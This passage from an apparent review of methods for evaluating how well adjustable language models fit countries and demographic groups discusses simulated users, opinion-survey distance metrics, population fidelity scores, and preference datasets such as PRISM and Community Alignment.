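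The same agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users wrote polite phrases in 39% of their messages, about twice the rate of real users.

Detailed profiles can make simulated conversations more realistic, but more detail is not always better. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, along with those people's ratings. When GPT-4o played the users without a profile, ratings of its conversations correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The best profiles raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For maths, the best profile described only how the person interacts, and simulators followed fewer of these interaction instructions as profiles grew longer.

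However, the profiles came from the same conversations that GPT-4o was imitating, so a developer who knows only a user's country and age shouldn't expect the same gain. The correlations also use averages over many users, for each assistant and each level of difficulty or type of document, so they show which assistants people rate highly overall. Among pairs of people who worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, 78.5% gave it different ratings, and 42% differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Accurate averages can therefore hide the differences between users that an adjustable model is supposed to serve.

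### Using stand-ins without mistaking them for a group

A simulated conversation cost Dou and colleagues about $0.10, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a real one. Researchers can also test every new version of a model with the same simulated users and requests. This makes simulated users well suited to checking whether a setting has the effect its label describes.

Reward-model scores alone can miss failures that are clear from reading the responses. Luo and colleagues plotted smooth fronts for several trained models on helpfulness and humour, then read some of the responses. When asked for a story about nuclear physics with 70% of the weight on humour, one model repeated that it wasn't sure it should tell one. A judge with a rubric for "cheerful and amusing" would probably have caught this. The judge could also check all 1,001 settings of a model with five objectives and discard those where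 the requested style never appears, leaving a manageable number for people to try.

The developer cannot learn from the judge whether the requested style was the right one. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) faced the same problem. It used a language model to rewrite search queries as if children, novices or non-native speakers had typed them. Human assessors agreed that the queries fitted these profiles, but the paper acknowledges that their agreement does not show that the queries resemble those of actual users.

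If a profile describes Brazilians as wanting warm, detailed answers but they actually want short ones, a model judge or an instructed rater will still reward long answers, because the profile is the standard they apply. The more closely they follow the profile, the more consistently they make this error. Evaluators who live in the country, like those Agarwal and colleagues recruited, can at least contradict the profile.

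## Opinion surveys as a test of fit to countries and demographic groups

Large opinion surveys contain answers that members of a group gave for themselves, which profiles and instructed raters lack. Polling organisations have asked representative samples thousands of questions about religion, family, work and politics, and they publish the results by country, age, income and other traits. An opinion-alignment test asks a language model the same questions and measures how far its answers are from a group's.

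### From a survey question to a score

For a question with four possible answers, running from "a great deal" to "not at all", the test compares the share of the group's members who gave each answer with the model's distribution over the same answers. Researchers can get the model's distribution by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters as its next token, by sampling many full answers and counting them, or by asking it to state the percentages. They then average the distance between the two distributions over all the questions, as in Elle's audit of reward models.

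The simplest distance is total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all answers y.

It is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It ignores the order of the answers, and Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, show why that matters. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is as far from the group as one that always answers "not at all". Both are at the maximum distance of 1. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, the step-counting measure that Elle applied to ordered answers. For K ordered answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

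W(P, Q) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ |P(1) + … + P(k) − Q(1) − … − Q(k)|, summed over k from 1 to K − 1.

The two models are now at distances of 1/3 and 1. Many studies use a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and, like total variation, ignores the order of the answers.

Most of this work uses three collections of survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, with separate results for 60 demographic groups. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Other researchers use the World Values Survey directly. It has run in seven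 waves since 1981, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, note that the latest covers 66 countries with more than 1,000 people in each. That wave ended in 2022, so a model that matches it today matches opinions at least four years old.

Without any adjustment, models fit some groups much better than others. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models and found that all of them were further from the views of the general US population than any of 60 American demographic groups were. The OpenAI models trained with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, even where the public was divided. Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia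 and parts of Europe and South America. The pattern persists in newer models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Liu and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and it wasn't especially close to China.

### Movement and fidelity

The test becomes relevant to adjustable models when researchers condition a model on a group and ask again. Wu and Bodhwani give a simple measure of whether this helped:

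Δ = D(unconditioned model, group) − D(conditioned model, group),

where D is any of the distances above. A positive Δ means that conditioning brought the model closer to the group. A large change in the answers doesn't guarantee this, because the answers can move in the wrong direction or overshoot.

Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, and it overshot. The model called this morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time with Russia in the prompt, while about 31% of Russians gave that answer. If we count only whether the answer was "unacceptable", the distance from Russian opinion rose from about 0.30 to 0.43, so Δ is −0.13, even though the answer moved 73 percentage points in the right direction. The model's written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, but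 42% of Russians called such relationships morally acceptable, an answer the model gave 0.5% of the time.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured movement and Δ separately for four recent models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. In one condition, the prompt stated that the user came from the country. In another, the model had to predict how someone from that country would answer. "Shift" is the distance between the model's answers to these prompts and its default answers in English.

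| Model | Shift, user's country stated | Δ, user's country stated | Shift, prediction | Δ, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Part of the gap between shift and Δ arises because the test compares a single answer from the model with the country's whole distribution. If a country splits 60 to 40 over two options, switching from the minority answer to the majority one is a shift of 1, but Δ is only 0.2. This applies to both prompts, however, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 gained ten times as much from one as from the other. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen evidently have information about countries that they mostly don't apply when they only know where the user lives. Perhaps they shouldn't apply it, since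 a Kenyan who asks a model whether most people can be trusted hasn't asked what other Kenyans think. The gains were concentrated in subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Changing the language of the questions instead has had mixed results. Durmus and colleagues' model stayed closest to Western countries even when asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the matching language left three of their four models slightly further from their targets than English did. Differences in method may account for some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues had models state percentages after seeing worked examples, Durmus and colleagues read next-token probabilities, and Wedgwood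 and colleagues used single answers.

Δ can also be positive even if the model doesn't use the group's name. If adding any description makes the model's answers less extreme, they may move closer to every group's answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing each group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. Among Americans, two groups' answers differ more when their levels of education are further apart. Llama-2-7B's answers didn't show this pattern when it was prompted with the groups' names. They did after it was fine-tuned on survey answers from 22 groups, even for levels of education that were absent from the training data.

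Suh and colleagues also give two reference values for interpreting the distances. On OpinionQA, a random sample of a group's own members is 0.031 away from the whole group, and a guess that gives every answer an equal share is 0.178 away. With the best of their prompts, Llama-3-70B reached 0.138, much closer to the equal-share guess than to the human sample. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.094. Demographic labels can therefore carry usable information about opinions, but a model may need training on real answers to use them well.

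### Building a population out of groups

A country's distribution of survey answers is the average of its groups' distributions, weighted by group size, and several methods try to predict it this way. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early example, trained six small models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each small model generates a comment on the question, a larger model predicts a distribution of answers given each comment, and the method averages these distributions. On GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance to the actual survey answers by 14.9% on average. The reduction was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising given the mainly American sources. Adding a small model trained on African cultural texts reduced the distance for African countries by a further 6.7%.

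The same system can answer for one group by choosing the comment that best reflects that group. With this method, Llama-2-13B's top answer matched the group's most common answer on 50.8% of OpinionQA questions, up from 45.6%. Suh and colleagues ran the method themselves and also found that it got the top answer right more often than plain prompting. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than the blind guess.

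These results are compatible. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers. A model that always gives the first answer matches the group's most common answer, but its distance from the group's distribution is 0.33. A blind guess that gives each answer an equal share has a distance of only 0.17. The model therefore looks better than the blind guess if the test checks only the most common answer, but worse if the test also counts the 60% of the group who chose other answers.

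*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) also represents disagreement within each group. For a given question and country, a language model chooses relevant traits, such as religion or education. The method combines these traits into groups, discards implausible combinations, and writes several differing viewpoints for each group. Another model predicts an answer distribution from each viewpoint, and the method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups. Across four models, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 8.4 to 26.4% relative to Modular Pluralism on GlobalOpinionQA and a subset about health and the environment. Writing only one viewpoint per group removed much of the benefit.

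Wu and colleagues found that giving every group equal weight generally worked better than weighting groups by their share of the population. The difference was small (a distance of 0.268 against 0.275 for one model) but surprising, because population weights would give the right answer if the predictions for each group were correct. But the predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population, and 60% of its members agree with a statement, but the model predicts 90%. In the other group, 30% agree, and the model predicts this correctly. Overall, 54% of the population agrees. Population weights give 78% and equal weights give 60%, which is closer only because equal weights reduce the influence of the bad prediction. The population weights were also approximate, because they treated traits such as age and religion as independent. The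 finding therefore doesn't show that small groups should get an equal say. Equal weighting also depends on how the researchers draw the groups, since splitting one group into two doubles its influence.

Errors in different groups can also cancel. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps two groups' rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so its total variation distance is 0.6 for each group but zero for the national population. A model that always predicted 0.5 would also match the national population perfectly, but its distance from each group would be only 0.3, so Δ for the swapped conditioning is −0.3.

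Wu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came only from errors cancelling at the national level. They reconstructed the answers of real subgroups from individual survey records, which were available for 79% of their groups. Using several viewpoints per group instead of one reduced the distance for subgroups by 30%, from 0.381 to 0.267, so cancelling errors don't fully explain the improvement. But averaging several viewpoints usually flattens a distribution, and a flatter distribution is closer to any group that disagrees internally. Researchers would have to compare the groups with each other to show that the method also reproduces the differences between them.

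### Population Fidelity

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, make that comparison. They build on work by Boelaert and colleagues, who described "machine bias" in 2025: language models vary too little between demographic groups, and the groups they misrepresent change arbitrarily from one model and topic to another. The newer study separates three requirements. Write hᵢ for the survey distribution of group i, mᵢ for the model's, and W for the Wasserstein distance.

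- Accuracy is 1 minus the average of W(hᵢ, mᵢ). It measures how close the model is to each group.
- Adaptability compares the amount of variation. A is the median distance between pairs of groups in the model, divided by the median distance between pairs in the survey. The score is the smaller of A and 1/A, so a model with half the real variation and one with double both get 0.5.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, W(hᵢ, hⱼ) and W(mᵢ, mⱼ), over all pairs of groups. It is high when groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model. Negative correlations count as zero.

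The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

da Silva and colleagues used answers about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust from five countries in the World Values Survey. They divided respondents by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which gave up to 687 groups, and described each group to the models in an interview-style prompt. They tested 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers. Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure was about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three components in 159 combinations.

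The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that ignores the description and gives every group the survey's overall average matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. The baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It has an advantage because it uses the real average, which the models have to estimate. Still, for most purposes a developer who knew only the national figures could do as well as a model given seven facts about each group.

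Most of the models without cultural fine-tuning varied too little between groups, as the earlier work had found. In nine cases a model varied more than the survey did, but the structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of them. The differences these models produced were largely not between the groups that really differ.

Sampling error probably lowers the structure scores. If each country contributed between one and two thousand people per wave, an average group has only about 20 to 45 members, so the survey's distances between groups are noisy and even a perfect model would score below 1. Randomly splitting each group's respondents into two halves and comparing them would show how high a score is attainable.

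The structure score also doesn't detect when a model reverses the groups' opinions. If we add a third group to Wu and Bodhwani's example, so that 80%, 40% and 20% choose option A, a model could predict 20%, 60% and 80%. The distances between groups would be the same as in the survey, so adaptability and structure would both be perfect. Only accuracy would be lower, at 0.53, and the overall score would be 0.81. The models in the study didn't benefit from this, since their structure scores were close to zero, but a developer who trains a model to raise the overall score would have to check accuracy separately.

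Fine-tuning a model towards a country can bring it closer to the country's average answers without making it represent the population better. da Silva and colleagues trained six models on World Values Survey questions with typical Mexican answers, then tested them on the four questions above, which weren't in the training data. The match with the average across Mexican groups improved by 0.038, while the overall fidelity score for Mexico changed by −0.010. That change is too small to call a decline, because individual comparisons varied by about 0.11 either way between repeated runs, but a developer who looked only at the average would have reported an improvement. Median adaptability for Mexico fell from 0.62 to 0.42, so the models had moved towards typical Mexican answers and become less responsive to differences among Mexicans.

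This is a natural result of training on one typical answer per question. Suh and colleagues instead trained a model on the full distribution of answers from each group, and it distinguished between the groups. But when da Silva and colleagues tried group-level training on one small model, structure remained its weakest component. It is therefore uncertain how far Suh and colleagues' result extends beyond American polls and broad groups.

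### Wording, order and method

All of these scores rely on the model giving reasonably stable answers. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 70% of the time, and 70% of a group agree with a statement. The model matches the group perfectly when "agree" comes first and is 0.4 away when it comes second. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, summarises evidence that answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of options, and that correcting for this makes the answer distributions more uniform. Santurkar and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions when they repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, so the problem doesn't invalidate every comparison, but a small Δ from a single ordering is weak evidence that a model fits a group.

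Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured instability from other sources. They asked twelve models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. For each model and question they calculated

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings of the prompt) / variation between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%), meaning that rewording the prompt and running it again changed a model's answer more than models typically differ from each other. Changing the prompt's tone between neutral, friendly and combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between real countries.

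The ratio is a demanding test, partly because its denominator is the spread between models. If twelve models all give nearly the same answer, the ratio is large even when that answer clearly sets them apart from most countries. The broad finding still held, since every model that gave enough answers fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression. So surveys can reveal a large, shared tilt, but they are poor at showing that one model is slightly closer to Japan than another. A developer who reports that a country prompt helped should show that the gain is larger than the effect of rewriting the prompt in a friendlier tone.

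Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested stability and two other assumptions: that fit on a few issues predicts fit on others, and that prompting can reliably make a model represent a culture. Their results raised serious doubts about all three. Santurkar and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that fit on some issues predicts fit on others, because they found that even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. A test on one subject can't show that a model fits a group's opinions in general.

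Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several methods and found significant differences between them. It also cites evidence that a model's most probable first token often differs from the answer it gives in free text. In da Silva and colleagues' study, the ranking of models was broadly the same with next-token probabilities as with sampled answers, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.88 on the overall score. Adaptability was more sensitive to the method, so the same model could seem to exaggerate differences between groups with one method and flatten them with the other. For some newer models, researchers have to sample answers, because a model that reasons before it answers may not provide usable next-token probabilities.

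### Survey answers and open-ended behaviour

Few people use a model to fill in questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues said it was an open question whether alignment on multiple-choice items carries over to conversation, and there is still little evidence on this. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which tested regional models on the World Values Survey and GlobalOpinionQA, cautions that questions without context don't capture how models behave when people use them for tasks such as writing.

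Some evidence does suggest that survey answers are related to decisions in concrete situations. Direct survey questions often produce neutral or cautious answers, so *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns survey items into dilemmas with a forced choice. In a check on whether these dilemmas track human responses, direct survey answers significantly predicted the choices for most of the values covered. But a statistically significant link can be weak, and choosing between two options is very different from drafting a speech or advising on a family dispute.

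*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against assuming, without evidence, that a model's questionnaire answers reflect its behavior. The paper is about agents, models that take actions instead of only replying, but part of its case rests on people, whose answers about hypothetical moral situations are generally a poor guide to what they do in real ones. This is a problem for the human side of an opinion-alignment test as well as the model side, because the survey records what people told an interviewer, sometimes to make a good impression. A model that matches the survey perfectly has matched a group's stated views, which may differ from how its members live or what they would ask a model to do.

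Researchers could test directly whether survey answers reflect what a model writes by giving it open-ended tasks as well. For example, they could ask a model survey questions about immigration with and without a country in the prompt, then have it write advice or arguments on the same subject under the same two conditions. If readers who didn't know which prompt was used could tell from the texts which way the survey answers had moved, the survey could usefully stand in for the longer tasks.

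### Sharing a group's opinions and serving its members

The best argument for counting a match with a group's opinions as a service to that group is that a model can hardly help people if it gives their views almost no probability. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 83% of Russians and 41% of Americans chose that answer. A model that assigns such a low probability to a common view could easily misjudge an audience or write a weak version of its arguments. Some users need the distribution of opinion itself. Wu and colleagues give the example of public health messages about vaccination, where the medical evidence may be clear but attitudes vary with religious belief and trust in institutions. An official planning a campaign would benefit from a model that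 predicts those attitudes accurately.

If 30% of a country's people believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model doesn't serve them by telling 30% of its users the same, and it could harm those who share the belief. An opinion about the world also differs from a preference about how an assistant should behave. Someone who wants less immigration may ask for the best arguments on the other side, or for help with a spreadsheet, where the opinion is irrelevant. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching some groups would mean reproducing racist views, and that steering can deepen polarisation. They offer OpinionQA as a way to examine models, not as a score to maximise. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) goes further and rejects comparison with survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment.

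The second argument is weak for a model meant to describe or predict a population, because distance from a good survey measures that model's success almost directly. The argument is much stronger for an assistant. Although a large distance is still a useful warning that the assistant may misunderstand a group, a small distance doesn't show that members would choose its responses over another model's, because nobody asked them about responses.

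The connection is weaker still for models that blend helpfulness and harmlessness, which none of these tests covers. A developer could survey an interpolated model at every setting and find the one whose answers best match each country's. But more weight on harmlessness might make the model choose "depends on the situation" more often. The model would then appear to suit the countries that gave that answer most, even if people there found its refusals just as irritating as people elsewhere do.

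## Recorded choices of identified people: PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record people's reactions to chatbot responses, along with information about who those people are. Survey answers show what members of a group think about religion or immigration, but not which chatbot response they would prefer.

### What PRISM recorded

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Project* through a website that pays people to take part in research. They sought samples of 300 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies and limited the number of participants in each, so that no region would dominate. They collected the data in November and December 2023.

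Participants first completed a profile in which they gave their age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education, employment and country, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They also used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that a model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a later analysis of PRISM, calls these ratings stated priorities.

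Most participants then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial where they live. After typing an opening message, a participant saw responses from up to four of 21 language models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at each later turn. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores, each linked to a participant's profile. If a participant scored two responses to the same message differently, researchers can treat the pair as a recorded choice.

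A developer could turn people's stated priorities into trade-off weights, so that a person who gives helpfulness 90 and safety 60 has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But the average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89, so many people's weights on these three would be almost equal. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values (an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26), and a single reward model can't measure that quality for everyone. Kirk and colleagues also asked, after each conversation, how much each quality had mattered in choosing a response, and the answers correlated only weakly with the stated priorities. The topic or the particular responses might explain the weak correlation, but a developer who turns stated priorities into a setting should check it against what people chose.

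### Predicting the choices of people left out

To test an adjustable model on PRISM, researchers can set aside some members of a group, pick a setting using the other members' choices, and see how well that setting predicts the choices of those they set aside. They need to divide the data by person. If half of someone's choices were in the training data and half in the test, a model could do well by learning that person's habits, without learning anything about the group. For group g and setting s, the result is

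A(g, s) = share of test choices by members of g in which s scores the chosen response higher.

A reward model gives the scores directly. For a model that writes text, one option is log πₛ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), which measures how much more likely the adjusted model is than the unadjusted one to produce response y to message x.

A model can beat the 50% expected from guessing without adjusting for groups, because almost everyone agrees that some responses are better than others. In *PEBS* (2026), one such reward model, trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants, predicted 64.00% of the choices of 278 others. A setting for Chile should therefore predict Chileans' choices better than a pooled model does. It should also predict them better than a setting for Canada does. Otherwise, the Chilean setting may just be a better model for everyone.

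A high score doesn't test how well the adjusted model writes, because nobody in PRISM saw its responses. The participants rated responses from 2023 models instructed to stay under 50 words. A model could rank those correctly and still write long, evasive or repetitive answers. The test also gives full credit for picking the better of two bad responses. One Canadian participant asked whether Joe Biden was too old for a second term and scored two responses 17 and 1. A model that ranks the first one higher gets full credit, even though it might not be able to write a response this person would like.

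### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, published in June 2026, is the most direct use of PRISM to test national groups. The researchers excluded the United States and the United Kingdom because they considered these countries to represent majority opinion. For each of seven other countries, they fitted a separate reward model, starting from a small one made by OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They trained on 85% of each country's participants and tested on the rest.

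The simplest approach is to fine-tune this model on all the training choices from one country. The researchers' own method, SCPO, adds two steps. It first discards most of the choices that the off-the-shelf model already predicts, since these say little about what is distinctive in the country. It then multiplies the influence of each remaining choice by

W = min( exp[(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β], 1 ),

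where r is the off-the-shelf model's score. If β is 1, a choice that contradicts the off-the-shelf model by one point has 37% of the normal influence, and one that contradicts it by three points has 5%.

The researchers reason that small disagreements reflect subtle differences in taste, whereas large ones may reflect extreme views or careless ratings. Some large disagreements do involve obviously faulty text, such as a reply about slicing a cheesecake that turns into computer code. But the rule would also suppress real, strong differences between a country and the off-the-shelf model, which is where a separate setting would be most useful.

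The table shows the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly. The last two columns show the same comparison using Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model.

| Country | OpenAssistant, off the shelf | OpenAssistant, fine-tuned | OpenAssistant, full SCPO | Tülu 3, off the shelf | Tülu 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 59.89 | 63.64 | 63.64 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 64.17 | 63.35 | 61.45 |
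| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 62.30 | 61.56 | 65.65 |
| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 60.26 | 66.18 | 65.04 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 63.39 | 51.64 | 52.19 |
| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 67.84 | 62.68 | 62.54 |
| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 66.09 | 68.79 | 69.55 |
| Average | 58.55 | 62.12 | 63.42 | 62.55 | 62.86 |

With OpenAssistant, fine-tuning on a country's choices raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and SCPO added another 1.3. The exception was South Africa, where fine-tuning on some people's choices made the model worse at predicting other people's choices, and SCPO only restored its original accuracy.

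The published percentages correspond to 281 test pairs for South Africa. The off-the-shelf model got 101 of them wrong. Fine-tuning corrected 26 of those mistakes but introduced about 32 new ones, and a net change of six pairs could easily be chance. Accuracy for South Africa also fell with Tülu 3, but that result comes from the same few test participants, so it doesn't rule out chance. Mexico has only 122 test pairs, so its accuracy has a standard error of more than four points, even if we treat each pair as independent. The paper's error bars are usually much smaller, but they come from repeating the training with the data in a different order and don't account for which people happened to be in the test set.

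Without country-specific fine-tuning, Tülu 3 was already slightly more accurate on average than the OpenAssistant model fine-tuned for each country, and fine-tuning it added just 0.3 points. The full SCPO method lowered its average to 61.79%, although the version that keeps all the choices and only adjusts their influence reached 63.01%. Much of OpenAssistant's improvement may therefore have come from learning what makes a response good in general, which Tülu 3 had already learned. Testing the Chilean model on Canadians' choices, and vice versa, would show how much of the gain is specific to a country, but the paper's tables report each model's results only for its own country.

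The researchers also had the OpenAssistant models score the answer options in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They measured similarity to each country's actual answers as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, expressed as a percentage. The average rose from 82.99% for the off-the-shelf models to 89.68% with SCPO, while an earlier method for predicting group preferences reached 83.27%. Chile, Mexico and Canada rose to about 92%, but Australia fell from 82.10% to 81.76%.

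This average covers only four of the seven countries. GlobalOpinionQA has no South African data, and the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel, where plain fine-tuning had beaten SCPO before they tuned its settings. As in Elle's audit, the similarity also depends on how evenly a model spreads its scores over the options, so a change in spread could bring the model closer to several countries at once. Comparing Chile's model with Mexico's answers would help rule this out.

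### When the candidate responses are too alike

A choice can reveal a preference only if the candidate responses differ in the relevant respect. Suppose two responses to a grieving person differ by d₁ in how far they affirm religious faith and by d₂ in warmth. If u₁ and u₂ measure how much the person cares about each, the chance of picking the first response is

P = σ(u₁d₁ + u₂d₂).

If both responses are secular, d₁ is zero and u₁ disappears from the formula. The choice then provides no information about how much the person cares about faith, and collecting thousands of similar choices wouldn't help.

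In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated whether this happens in practice. They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. One was the ordinary output of a Llama model. The researchers had prepared the other three, two to represent opposing values and one to represent a balance between them.

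The analysis uses two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (a concern for economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each choice scores 1 if it is secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension is the average over their choices. Most people were near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers in all four corners.

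The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular and self-expressive, and the models matched only 41% of the human scores. A person counted as matched if their scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The calculation leaves out every occasion on which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama response, so the 41% measures how well the models cover the range of values people chose, not the share of people who like what the models write. The tilt towards secular and self-expressive values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

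Developers usually obtain candidate responses by running one or more models several times independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from a model this way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. When they instead asked a model for all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of response makes another of the same type less likely. A person who always wanted the traditional response could express that preference in about 60 of 100 choices instead of 15.

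To test whether this affects what a model can learn, the researchers paired PRISM's opening messages with three sets of candidate responses: PRISM's original responses from 21 models, independent responses from one Llama model, and negatively correlated responses from that same Llama model. PRISM's participants took no part in this experiment. Instead, for each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the response that fitted it better, as a user who cared only about that value would. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to these choices with four methods, three of which involved fine-tuning.

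With PRISM's original responses, all four methods failed to steer the models towards the chosen value, even though the simulated user consistently picked the response that better expressed it, such as the more traditional one. The fine-tuned models beat the unadapted ones little more often than chance. With negatively correlated responses, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the exact win rates aren't reliable estimates of people's judgments. But GPT-4o judged all three sets, so the contrast between them is good evidence that PRISM's candidate responses caused the failure.

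PRISM can still reveal preferences about features that varied among the recorded responses. Kirk and colleagues found that participants scored refusals about 9 points lower and numbered lists about 7 points higher, other things being equal. But failure on PRISM would be weak evidence against a setting that makes a model more religious, because the setting might match people's wishes in a way that the recorded responses barely cover.

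The project's second result was the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. The annotators were not among the 15,000 survey participants but come from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. In the opening turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary Llama response.

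In PRISM, people wrote their own messages, and different groups asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues tested 638 possible links between personal traits and topics and found 73 significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce about six. If a model predicts Israelis' choices poorly, the reason could therefore be their preferences or the subjects they raised. Community Alignment avoids this problem on 2,582 prompts, because at least ten annotators chose from the same four responses to each one. If younger and older annotators choose differently on these prompts, the reason can only be their preferences or carelessness.

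### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also had different people judge the same text, then trained models on their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive.

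Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression and appear to describe odds. If so, the differences are smaller than they sound. For example, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a given toxicity level, a man would have a 45% chance.

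Disagreement within groups was much larger. Two women, for example, often disagreed about what was toxic. Within every group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

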